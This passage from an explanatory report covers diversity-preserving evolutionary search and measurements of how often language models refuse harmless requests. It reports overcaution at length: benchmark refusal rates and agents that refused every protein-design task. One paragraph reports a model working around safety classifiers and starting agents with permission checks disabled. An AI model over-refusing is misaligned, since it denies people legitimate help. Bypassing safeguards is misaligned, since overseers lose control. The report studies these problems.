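| No identical strings | almost never | small compared with √n |
| No equal scores | almost never | any polynomial size |
| Probabilistic crowding | almost never | any size |
| Deterministic crowding | with probability at least 1 − 2^(−m+1) | any size |
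| Fitness sharing | always | 3 or more |
| Clearing, σ = n/2 | always | n²/4 or more |

### Islands that exchange solutions

An island model divides the population into groups, called islands, that evolve separately and send copies of good solutions to their neighbours at regular intervals. Between exchanges, a mistake on one island doesn't affect the others.

Sudholt describes a function that he and Lässig constructed to show when the exchanges matter. The string consists of blocks, which the search must fill with ones from left to right. At the start of a block, a run of zeros earns as much as a run of ones, and a search chooses zeros about half the time. The reward for zeros soon stops growing, and the search must then flip them all at once to recover.

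With ten blocks, a single search makes every choice correctly about once in 1,024 runs. With twenty isolated islands, at least one succeeds about 2% of the time. If the islands exchange solutions after each block, only one needs to choose correctly on each block, because the others copy it. Over the whole run, the chance that all 20 choose wrongly on the same block is about 1 in 100,000. Lässig and Sudholt prove that communicating islands need polynomial time on such functions, while isolated islands or a single large population need exponential time.

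The exchanges help because each choice has a fair chance of being correct. If only one start in a million led to the correct choice, 20 islands would rarely include one worth copying.

### MAP-Elites and the choice of index

MAP-Elites keeps a table of solutions sorted by type. The user chooses one or more features and divides their possible values into cells. At each step, the algorithm copies a random stored solution, mutates the copy and finds the cell where it belongs. It stores the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy scores at least as well as the solution already there, so solutions compete only with others in the same cell.

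*Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) analyses an algorithm that stores strings in a map with one cell for each possible number of ones, so a 20-bit Trap has 21 cells. A string with nine ones scores worse than one with ten, but the algorithm keeps it because the cell for nine is empty. A single flip can then fill the cell for eight, and so on down to zero. To move down from a cell with i ones, the algorithm must choose that cell, with a chance of at least 1/21, and flip one of the i ones and nothing else, with a chance of about 0.019 × i. Starting from ten ones, it reaches all zeros in at most about 3,300 steps on average, while the (1+1) EA needs about 10²⁶.

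This map needs at most about n² log n steps to solve any function that depends only on the number of ones. But it is slower on easy problems. On OneMax it takes about n² log n steps, compared with n log n for the (1+1) EA, because it spends most of its time on cells that don't help it reach the optimum.

An index unrelated to the trap gives no such help. If the map recorded only the first digit, one cell would hold the false peak, 20 ones. The other would hold a zero followed by 19 ones, the best string beginning with zero other than the global optimum. The search would still need 19 flips to get from that string to the optimum.

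An index can also fail even when it looks relevant. Bossek and Sudholt warn that their proof no longer holds if someone swaps the meaning of zero and one for some of the bits, though this changes only the problem's labels. Suppose the first ten bits of a 20-bit Trap are swapped. The global optimum is now ten ones followed by ten zeros, and the false peak is ten zeros followed by ten ones. Both strings have ten ones, so they compete for the same cell. Once every cell holds its best string other than the optimum, the stored strings closest to the optimum are all zeros and all ones, each ten flips away. The expected wait is then on the order of 10¹⁴ steps.

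MAP-Elites can also help on problems not designed to suit it. In *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) compare it with a standard algorithm that has the same population size and mutations but makes every child compete with the worst member of the population. One task is to choose at most k items when each added item brings diminishing returns. MAP-Elites, indexed by the number of items chosen, reaches at least 63% of the best possible value in polynomial expected time. On some instances, the standard algorithm needs exponential time to get much beyond half of the best value. The other task, set cover, is to choose the sets with the lowest total weight that together contain all of m elements. MAP-Elites finds a solution with at most ln m + 1 times the minimum weight in polynomial time, while the standard algorithm can need exponential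 time to get below 2^(m+1)/m times the minimum. For m = 10, these bounds are about 3.3 and 205 times the minimum.

Qian and colleagues attribute the difference to stepping stones, meaning that a good solution in one cell can be a small change away from a good solution in the next. *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem* (Dang, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example. Its map has a cell for every pair of places in a road network, and each cell stores the shortest route found between them. If the shortest route from A to D passes through B and then C, the part from A to C is also a shortest route. Once the map holds that part, adding one road completes the route to D. The example shows why the map works, although standard algorithms already solve this problem efficiently.

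### Preferring rare scores

Frequency fitness assignment (FFA) needs no description of the solutions. It counts how often each score has come up and selects solutions with rarer scores. In the single-string version, the algorithm mutates the parent to make a child, adds 1 to the counts for both their scores, and replaces the parent if the count for the child's score is no higher than the count for the parent's. It records the best solution so far but doesn't use it to guide the search.

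At Trap's false peak, the count for the peak's score goes up at every step. It soon exceeds the count for the score of a neighbour with one fewer 1, and the search moves down. Weise and colleagues prove that FFA behaves identically on Trap and OneMax. Each function gives every number of 1s its own score, and the two functions differ only in what those scores are. If a run on each function starts from the same string with the same random numbers, the counts match at every step, so every comparison has the same result and both runs visit the same strings in the same order. The argument also covers Jump, however wide its gap.

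In experiments with 32-bit strings, the FFA version of the (1+1) EA needed an average of about 1,620 steps on both OneMax and Trap. The ordinary version needs about 160 steps on OneMax, but on Trap it needs far more than any computer could perform. The measured times for FFA grew roughly like n² log n, though the experiments don't prove that rate. FFA also did well on logic problems that require satisfying every condition in a list. With 75 variables, the ordinary algorithm succeeded in 58% of runs within ten billion steps, and the FFA version succeeded in all of them.

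FFA needs a problem with few possible scores. If nearly every solution has its own score, all the counts stay low and the search becomes almost a random walk. FFA also works poorly when many solutions share a score. The Plateau function replaces the valley in Jump with a flat stretch, where the score doesn't show whether the search is getting closer to the optimum. In a follow-up, Weise and colleagues found that FFA didn't help two simple algorithms on Plateau but did help a third, which changes its own mutation rate during the run.

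FFA would move a trapped learner out of inaction, because a score of zero would have become common. But it would favor a rare score of −100 as much as a rare score of 100, so the learner would also explore actions that cause the worst accidents.

### Novelty search in a maze

Novelty search compares what candidates do rather than what they score. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe the procedure, which replaces the usual fitness score in an evolutionary algorithm:

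1. Run each candidate and record a description of its behaviour, such as where a robot ends up.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past ones.
3. Calculate the average distance to them, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the i-th nearest behaviour. This is the candidate's novelty.
4. Let the most novel candidates reproduce, and add any whose novelty exceeds a threshold to the archive.

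The experimenters use the objective only to decide when to stop. A robot that stands still may count as novel at first, but not once the archive contains several that did the same.

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on a simulated robot that had to find its way through a maze using distance sensors and a rough compass pointing to the goal. They evolved the robot's neural network with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. In the objective-based runs, a robot scored more the closer it finished to the goal. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal, and to get out of the ones in the hard maze, the search had to pass through much lower scores. The novelty runs described a robot's behaviour by its final position. A third set of runs selected robots at random. The number of successful runs was:

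| Maze | Novelty | Objective | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, while objective search needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, objective search did no better than random selection.

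The objective-based runs failed even though NEAT already includes a diversity rule, a form of fitness sharing. The rule protects networks with different structures, but two very different networks can drive a robot into the same dead end. Novelty search treats those two networks as alike because they lead to the same behavior.

*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) found a similar gap in a hard maze, which novelty search solved after an average of about 28,000 evaluations and objective search after about 74,000. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that differs from what recent trends predict, needed about 24,000. Its advantage over novelty search was larger in an even harder maze, where it needed about 76,000 evaluations and novelty search needed about 116,000.

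Mazes suit a method that rewards reaching new places, so Lehman and Stanley also evolved a two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, robots from novelty search walked an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for robots from objective search. The best distances were 13.7 and 6.8 metres, respectively. Objective search selects robots that fall as far forward as possible, which doesn't lead to walking. More than 40% of its runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps.

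### Describing behaviour

Novelty search compares descriptions of behavior, so the choice of description determines which differences count as novel. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) notes that this choice directly affects how well the method works. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, call it the hardest part of using the method.

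Lehman and Stanley tested several descriptions of the robot's behavior in the hard maze, some more detailed than others. The search still solved the maze reliably when they recorded the robot's position at 200 moments instead of only at the end. The search took about three times as long, but still usually succeeded, when they used a grid so coarse that it could distinguish only 16 final positions.

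The search did worst when it described each robot only by its final distance from the goal, which was also the objective. It solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. A robot in a dead end can be as far from the goal as a robot on the right route, so the search treated them as the same and could discard the useful one. The coarse grid combined only places that were close together, so a robot further along the route still counted as different. This suggests that a good description can leave out a lot, as long as it separates the trap from the steps that lead out of it.

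### Novel but useless

With two outer walls removed, the robot could leave the maze and stop anywhere in the empty space around it. Each new stopping place counted as novel but didn't help the robot learn to get round walls, and novelty search succeeded in only 5% of runs. Objective search did no better, so this result is not a reason to prefer it.

Woolley and Stanley agree that novelty search can get lost in very large spaces. They had a person look at the candidates on a screen and pick the promising ones. The person could then ask for novel variations of them or for ordinary optimisation. This was three to four times faster than novelty search alone in the same two mazes. The person could judge which new behaviours were worth developing, while the novelty measure only scored how new they were. The improvement may be smaller where people can't easily see which candidates are promising.

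Novelty search also does not reward improving a solution after finding it. In the maze, it would keep looking for new stopping places long after one robot had reached the goal. Lehman and Stanley suggest using the objective to refine what novelty search finds, or rewarding novelty and progress on the objective together. They cite experiments by Mouret in which novelty alone found the goal fastest, but combining it with the objective produced more exact solutions.

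They also suggest rewarding novelty only among candidates that meet a minimum standard. A safety limit could be that standard, and it would stop the search from collecting new kinds of accident. But like the death penalty in constrained optimisation, it could block routes to a good policy that pass through unsafe ones.

### Deep networks and deceptive rewards

Researchers have since applied these methods to the larger networks used in deep reinforcement learning. Segal and Sipper (2022), in *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution*, trained networks with two layers of 256 units to steer through a simulated maze. The direct path to the exit led into a dead end. At each step the agent lost points equal to its distance from the exit, and it gained 10,000 points for reaching it. The agent therefore lost more points at first by backing out of the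 dead end than by staying in it.

Segal and Sipper explain that a genetic algorithm selecting on reward would eliminate any agent that backed out but didn't then head for the exit. An agent could therefore escape only if a single mutation produced both movements. Novelty search rewards backing out by itself, because the agent ends up somewhere new. But once an agent has reached the exit, novelty search has difficulty making it faster, because a quicker route to the same place is hardly novel.

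The paper's combined method selects some parents for novelty and the rest for reward. It starts by choosing three-quarters of the parents for novelty, then raises that share by ten percentage points after each generation in which the best reward fails to improve and lowers it by ten after each improvement. Over 40 trials per task, the combined method beat novelty search in most settings and roughly matched the genetic algorithm, and in some settings it beat both. In a version where the agent lost one point per step wherever it was, the combined method kept improving after novelty search had levelled off. A fixed loss per step gives no direction to follow until some agent finds the exit, so that version tests a lack of guidance rather than deception.

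This is one simple maze, and Segal and Sipper chose their settings by limited trial and error. But Qian and colleagues cite other experiments, by Conti and others (2018) and Parker-Holder and others (2020), in which diversity helped agents explore environments with deceptive rewards. They also cite work by Colas and others (2020) on environments where rewards are rare.

### What the successes have in common

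The methods that crossed a valley kept low-scoring candidates that differed from the trap in a way that mattered for leaving it. Small changes could turn one of those candidates into the next, and there were few enough distinct types to explore. Grouping candidates by their number of ones meets these conditions on Trap, as does grouping them by a robot's final position in a walled maze. Deterministic crowding and islands don't cross a valley. They succeed when enough searches start, or make each choice, on the right side of it.

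The earlier example of a learner that must become both willing and accurate shows how this could apply to inaction. Its score was p(2.6a − 1.8), where p is the share of requests it considers and a is its accuracy. A learner that considers half of all requests with 50% accuracy scores −0.25, so ordinary selection would replace it with one that does nothing and scores 0. A MAP-Elites map indexed by p would keep it in a separate cell. Within that cell, more accurate learners score higher, so accuracy can improve until considering more requests raises the score. This requires the map to keep harmful learners.

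An index based on something unrelated, such as the length of the learner's replies, would not protect a learner that considers requests with poor accuracy, because doing nothing would beat it in every cell. If no learner could exceed the break-even accuracy of 69%, inaction would end up as the best entry even in the map indexed by p.

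## How often do trained language models refuse harmless requests?

In tests from 2026, some language models refused none of the harmless requests and others refused more than 90%. The rate depends on the model, the subject, and whether the provider runs a separate filter that can block a request regardless of how the model would have replied. With the filters off, recent models refuse very little on broad sets of sensitive questions. In a few subjects, such as protein design, some deployed systems refuse most requests.

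### How tests count refusals

A test of over-refusal needs harmless prompts that look dangerous, like the question about killing a Linux process. It also needs prompts that really are dangerous, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. A person or a program must then label each reply as an answer or a refusal.

Röttger and colleagues created XSTest, the first benchmark devoted to over-refusal. They wrote 250 safe prompts by hand in ten categories and added 200 unsafe lookalikes. Two people and GPT-4 labelled the models' replies on a four-level scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models, now marks the test as saturated, meaning that top models score too close to the maximum for it to tell them apart.

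OR-Bench applied the same idea to 80,000 prompts and found that, across 32 models, those with stronger safety training also tended to over-refuse more. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page lists scores for 26 older models on a sample of 150 harmless and 150 toxic prompts. A program searches each reply for refusal phrases and counts it as correct if the model answered a harmless prompt or refused a toxic one. A version of GPT-4 from early 2024 scored highest, at 92%, while Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B scored lowest, at 50%. A model would score 50% by either refusing every prompt or answering every prompt, so the combined score doesn't show which mistake a model makes.

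### RefusalBench

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts form 47 matched triples, each with the same task for three targets of increasing risk. In one triple, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to the target. The benign version names EGFR, a human protein. The borderline version names a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the "dual-use" version names a bacterial toxin that the US government regulates as a potential weapon. Because the task stays the same, a difference in refusals within a triple should come from the target.

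Each model answered each prompt five times. Its system prompt, the instructions given before a user's question, described it as a helpful research assistant and didn't mention safety. Three other language models, none from the developer of the model they were judging, sorted the replies into five classes: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-response. An indirect refusal deflects the question or answers a narrower one. Each reply received the label chosen by the majority of judges. The refusal rates below combine direct and indirect refusals.

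On average, the models refused 20.0% of benign prompts, 33.6% of borderline ones and 41.8% of dual-use ones. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 94.6% (Kimi K2.6). There was no detectable difference between models from American and Asian companies, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one.

An overall refusal rate doesn't show whether a model refuses the right prompts, so Weidener and colleagues also calculated Youden's J, a measure from medical testing. Here it is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign prompts, so a model that refused everything or nothing would score 0. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of dual-use prompts and 3.0% of benign ones, so its J is 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787. That was the highest in the test, although Grok ranked only seventh by overall refusals. Kimi K2.6 refused the most, but its J is 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038.

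This version of J assumes that a good model refuses dual-use prompts, which is debatable. A protein that binds to a toxin could be part of an antidote, and the prompts present the work as ordinary research. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that leave much less room for doubt. Each asks for a procedure to enhance a harmful property and gives no medical or defensive purpose. Eight models refused at least 95% of these:

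| Model | Refused, benign | Refused, dual-use | Refused, clearly dangerous | J from dual-use prompts | J from clearly dangerous prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
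| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 | 0.085 |

Gemini scores poorly on one version of J and very well on the other. The online leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, ranks models by the version based on clearly dangerous prompts.

All eight models refuse nearly every clearly dangerous prompt, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts range from 3.0% to 91.5%. A model can therefore refuse dangerous requests without refusing many harmless ones. This range doesn't show that the overcautious models are trapped, because the companies trained these models with different rewards. A policy like Grok's might not score higher under the reward that produced Kimi K2.6.

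A low over-refusal rate is not very informative by itself. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused almost no benign prompts, but each also refused only one of 75 attempts at the clearly dangerous prompts.

Refusal rates also leave out partial help. Across the whole test, 15.8% of replies complied only in part, replacing some of the substance with caveats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview replied this way to 64% of dual-use prompts. Weidener and colleagues did not assess how useful or how dangerous these partial answers were.

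The judges can also mislabel replies. In a follow-up with a different set of judges, one judge applied the label "non-responsive" to 58% of the replies it graded, even though those replies contained long technical answers. Without a system prompt, DeepSeek R1 refused 93% of the follow-up prompts if non-responses count as refusals, and 15% if they don't.

### Refusals that come from a filter

A refusal in these tests may come from a classifier rather than the trained model, and the user gets no answer in either case. Many providers run classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and replies and block any that look dangerous.

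Much of the over-refusal that Weidener and colleagues measured in Anthropic's models seems to come from a content-filter layer. When those models refused any of the 15 clearly dangerous prompts, the refusal was always a content-filter notice. In the main test, 2,218 of the models' 2,223 refusals carried the same reason code, "safety policy", which suggests that they came from a few fixed templates rather than a new assessment of each request.

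The agreement between models also suggests that a shared filter caused the refusals. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 received the same prompts in 703 matched trials, and one refused where the other didn't in only six of them. A shared filter would produce this result, while two models with different training would be unlikely to agree so closely on their own.

Weidener and colleagues also tried four other system prompts on 36 of the questions. One told the model to refuse when in doubt, which raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from zero to 86.7%. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate varied by only 5.6 percentage points across all four system prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 6.7. A filter that looks only at the question would also give stable refusal rates, because the system prompt wouldn't affect it.

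This last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because Opus 4.7 already refused 97% of these questions under the original system prompt and its rate could hardly rise. Sonnet 4.6 started with a lower refusal rate on the benign questions, and that rate rose from 41.7% to 61.7% when the system prompt described the user as an accredited researcher. The system prompt therefore affected Anthropic's model, its filter or both.

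After adjusting for task and risk level, Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of a refusal were 21 times higher with Anthropic's models than with the others (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 78). They attribute the difference to the whole route by which a user reaches the model, not to the trained model alone. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, refusals of benign prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, while refusals of dual-use prompts stayed at 100%. Either new training or a stricter filter could have caused the rise. Applied Scientific Intelligence later measured 57% for Opus 4.8, though with two of the three judges replaced.

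A filter that blocks harmless requests is not evidence of a learning trap, because the developer can adjust the filter or switch it off without retraining the language model. Filters usually block such requests because the developer has chosen to accept false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes such a choice. The company chose "a wider safety margin" because the model had become better at cyberattacks, and it expected its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless work.

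### Refusal rates with the filters off

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model behind different filters. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 has looser filters for biology and cybersecurity and is open only to vetted users. Anthropic left out the additional safeguards it applies in production for the refusal tests in the September 2026 card, so the results are more relevant to whether training can trap a model in over-refusal than RefusalBench's figures for Claude are.

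The test prompts cover 16 sensitive subject areas in seven languages. Half of the table below comes from the bare model, which developers reach through the API, and half from the same model on the claude.ai website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions:

| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests, API | Harmless requests refused, API | Safe replies to harmful requests, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
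|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |

Even the most cautious combination of model and setting, Sonnet 5 on the website, refused only about one harmless request in 65. The system prompt made every model both safer and more likely to over-refuse, so written instructions can shift the balance without further training. But safety and over-refusal don't have to rise together. Fable 5 gave slightly more safe replies than Sonnet 5 in both settings and refused fewer harmless requests.

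These results come from a company testing its own models on prompts it chose, and other prompts might be harder. Still, the gap between Fable 5 with and without its filters is so large that the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain it. Without the filters, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests. Even if all those refusals fell in one of the 16 subject areas, and the areas were equally large, the rate there would be only about 0.16%. With the filters on, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

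The filters intervened much less in ordinary use. When they block a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. The same article states that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in a general benchmark, mostly science questions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. A scientist could therefore find the same model much more cautious than a novelist would.

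In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals.

### A safety score that counts compliance

In *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, introduced a Safety Index on 1 December. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers. The company says it includes both because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the highest score. The same can happen under a training reward that measures only harm.

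The index draws on five tests. Four are adapted from public tests, including OR-Bench, and Artificial Analysis developed the fifth to see whether common tricks can get round a model's refusals. The harmful and harmless requests concern the same types of harm, so a model can't do well just by avoiding a subject. The company limited this first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right reply is a matter of judgement. This makes the labels more reliable than those in RefusalBench's dual-use category, but it excludes many of the requests on which an overcautious model is most likely to go wrong.

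The index gives refusals more weight than compliance because the harms are so serious. This weighting affects how well the score guards against a do-nothing policy. If the index were a weighted average with two-thirds of the weight on refusals, a model that refused everything would score 67% and one that answered everything would score 33%. A model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 93%. Refusing everything would therefore score lower than this model but still higher than answering everything, whereas Youden's J gives both extremes 0.

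The index also mixes trained behaviour with filtering. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, with whatever filters those include. It runs models with downloadable weights on its own machines without safety classifiers, since a determined attacker could do the same. This is sensible for comparing the products people can use, but a proprietary model's high refusal rate could come from its filter, so readers can't infer the effect of training from the score alone.

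### Agents that refuse whole tasks

A language-model agent carries out a task in many steps using software tools. If it refuses a necessary step, the whole task ends, whereas a chatbot that refuses one question can still answer the next. Language-model agents are therefore more similar than chatbots to the robots and simulated agents that stopped moving.

Cai and colleagues found the clearest example with ABLE, a benchmark in which agents use the protein-design programs ProteinMPNN and AlphaFold3. Weidener and colleagues report that three of the six leading models tested refused every task, even though the tools were available and the tasks were within technical reach. Within this benchmark, those three agents followed a do-nothing policy. The result does not show whether training or a filter caused the refusals, or how the same agents would behave in another subject.

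Occasional refusals can also add up over a long task. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of refusing at each of ten steps, it will finish about 60% of the time. At 33%, roughly the rate at which three of the Claude models refused benign prompts in RefusalBench, it would finish less than 2% of the time. In practice, refusals aren't independent, so the completion rate would depend on what the task requires. If an agent always refuses enzyme design but never refuses protein structure prediction, it will fail only the projects that include enzyme design.

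Agents can refuse harmful requests without refusing every request on the same subject. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 as a coding and computer-use agent, the model refused malicious requests about as often as other recent Claude models and still helped with harmless security work.

An agent can also fail to act without refusing, by asking permission for steps that need none or by making plans without ever acting on them. A program that searches for refusal phrases would miss both, so a test has to check whether the agent finished the work and whether each question it asked was necessary.

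Some recent agents have made the opposite mistake, working around obstacles that would have stopped an agent that had learned to avoid penalties by doing nothing. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission controls. In even rarer cases, it started other agents with their permission checks disabled. The model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases, which made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

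### Collapse or selective caution?

The evidence suggests that models are over-cautious in some subjects rather than all of them. If safety training had caused a general collapse into inaction, a model would refuse harmless requests in every subject. Some Claude models refuse a third or more of benign protein-design prompts, but models in the same family, without filters, refuse fewer than 1% of harmless requests across 16 sensitive areas.

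Refusal rates vary widely by task, even within protein design. When the target was a harmless human protein, Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure, 34% of requests to design a binding protein and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. For borderline targets, they refused 35% of requests to write analysis scripts and all other requests. By contrast, GPT-5.5 refused 97% of scripting requests but only 57% of structure prediction requests across all risk levels. DeepSeek R1 rarely refused, but most of its refusals were also of scripting requests.

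Kimi K2.6 comes closest to a collapse, refusing more than 90% of RefusalBench prompts at every level of risk. But RefusalBench covers only protein design, so the model may still answer questions about cooking or tax law. Likewise, the three agents that refused every ABLE task may still accept other kinds of task. If any of these systems is caught in a trap, the trap probably affects only certain kinds of request.

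## Why do language models over-refuse, and is the cause a trap?

Over-refusal appeared soon after safety training began. In 2022 Anthropic found that training an assistant to be harmless had also made it evasive, because the people rating its replies rewarded evasion when a request was harmful. According to Lambert, the best-known case came in 2023 with Meta's Llama 2 chat models.

Lambert attributes over-refusal partly to the training method and partly to the developers' guidelines for collecting data, which set how the model should weigh safety against other abilities. Finished models didn't always strike the intended balance. The accepted remedy is to change the data. Lambert adds that a model that has had extensive post-training can be much harder to change than one that has only learned to continue text.

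Three studies from 2026 examine how training data can cause unintended over-refusal. They deal mostly with supervised fine-tuning, which has no safety penalty for a model to avoid.

### Refusal spreads to prompts with similar gradients

Lu, Xu and colleagues (*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, 2026) fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then gave safe replies to more than 90% of toxic prompts, but all three refused over 20% of the harmless prompts in XSTest that resemble toxic ones. Refusals of both kinds of prompt rose together during training. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing an ordinary prompt, such as a question about how hurricanes form, reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

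Language models over-refuse because all prompts share the same parameters. To first order, training on prompt x changes the chance of refusing prompt x′ in proportion to K(x′, x), a measure of how much the two prompts' gradients overlap. Lu and colleagues estimated K for 25 toxic prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The overlap between toxic prompts and look-alikes was high from the start and stayed high, so ordinary fine-tuning did not separate them.

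A toy model shows how training on harmful prompts can cause over-refusal. Suppose a language model calculates a refusal score from two features of a prompt, a dangerous-sounding word and a harmful intention. A harmful prompt has both features, and a harmless look-alike has only the word. Each update that teaches the model to refuse the harmful prompt adds the same amount to both features' weights, so the look-alike's score rises half as fast. If both refusal rates start at 5%, the look-alike's reaches 50% when the harmful prompt's reaches 95%. Further training on the harmful prompt raises both rates.

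Lu and colleagues' remedy, DCR, adds a stage before safety fine-tuning, which is itself unchanged. The added stage uses 250 look-alikes and 500 toxic prompts to train the model to represent the two groups differently in one of its middle layers. Lu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this also lowers the limit on how much the groups' gradients can overlap. With DCR, the share of OR-Bench prompts answered rose from 34% to 71% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and from 59% to 85% for a Llama model with 8 billion. Safe replies to toxic prompts fell by only one or two percentage points. Ordinary replies got slightly worse in both models, with a language model acting as judge picking the DCR version about 46% of the time.

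The more obvious remedy, adding look-alikes with helpful answers to the safety data, raised the Qwen model's figure only to 53%.

### Harmless phrases that trigger refusal

Harmful requests usually contain a lot of harmless language. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents. Without the harmful part, it becomes a request for how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. They call this harmless remainder a refusal trigger because fine-tuning has paired its wording with refusal. They used GPT-4o to extract triggers from the harmful training data and to write three paraphrases of each, moving progressively further from the original.

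They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 from which someone had removed the safety training, and measured how often it refused these harmless requests:

| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on harmful examples only | Harmless examples given 80% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Looser paraphrase | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
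| Loosest paraphrase | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The third column is the most direct report of near-total refusal after training on harm alone, though it covers only requests derived from the training data. Reinforcement learning can also cause over-refusal. Kim and colleagues' model began refusing harmless requests when the reward measured only harm. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) warns that optimising only for safety can make a model degenerate, and it describes a reward that also counts helpfulness and refusals.

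Distance from the triggers made a clear difference once training included harmless examples. A second test, on a Llama 2 model and a separate set of ordinary requests, gave a similar result. The requests the model refused were closer to the triggers in its internal representations than those it answered.

The remedy is to use the triggers themselves as the harmless training data, paired with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general instructions from a public collection called Alpaca. They tested both kinds of data with fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, starting from the same Llama 3 model. The last column of the table gives the share of harmful requests in one test set that the model did not refuse:

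| Training | Harmless data | Maths refused | Database questions refused | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0% | 0.8% | 16.8% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuning | general | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | triggers | 1.0% | 5.4% | 59.2% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | general | 0% | 2.1% | 98.5% | 0.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | triggers | 0% | 1.3% | 57.1% | 9.7% |

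A model that refuses 96% of grade-school maths problems is close to a do-nothing policy. Lu and colleagues took a similar number of instructions from the same collection and saw much milder over-refusal, so the data don't make this outcome inevitable. The weighting of the examples or the choice of model probably mattered too. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", a method that can mislabel replies.

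The table largely supports Lambert's view about data. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, changing the harmless examples cut refusals by about 40 percentage points under either method, while changing the method made almost no difference. But the method affected how far refusal spread. With general instructions as the harmless data, the fine-tuned model refused nearly all maths problems, while the model trained with reinforcement learning refused none.

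### Look-alikes with the right answers

Models can learn to over-refuse even when their training data include correct, helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) investigates why, using a training set of 200 harmful requests, 200 plainly harmless ones and 100 of these look-alikes.

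They compare two possible replies to the same look-alike, a refusal and a helpful answer. The refusal margin is

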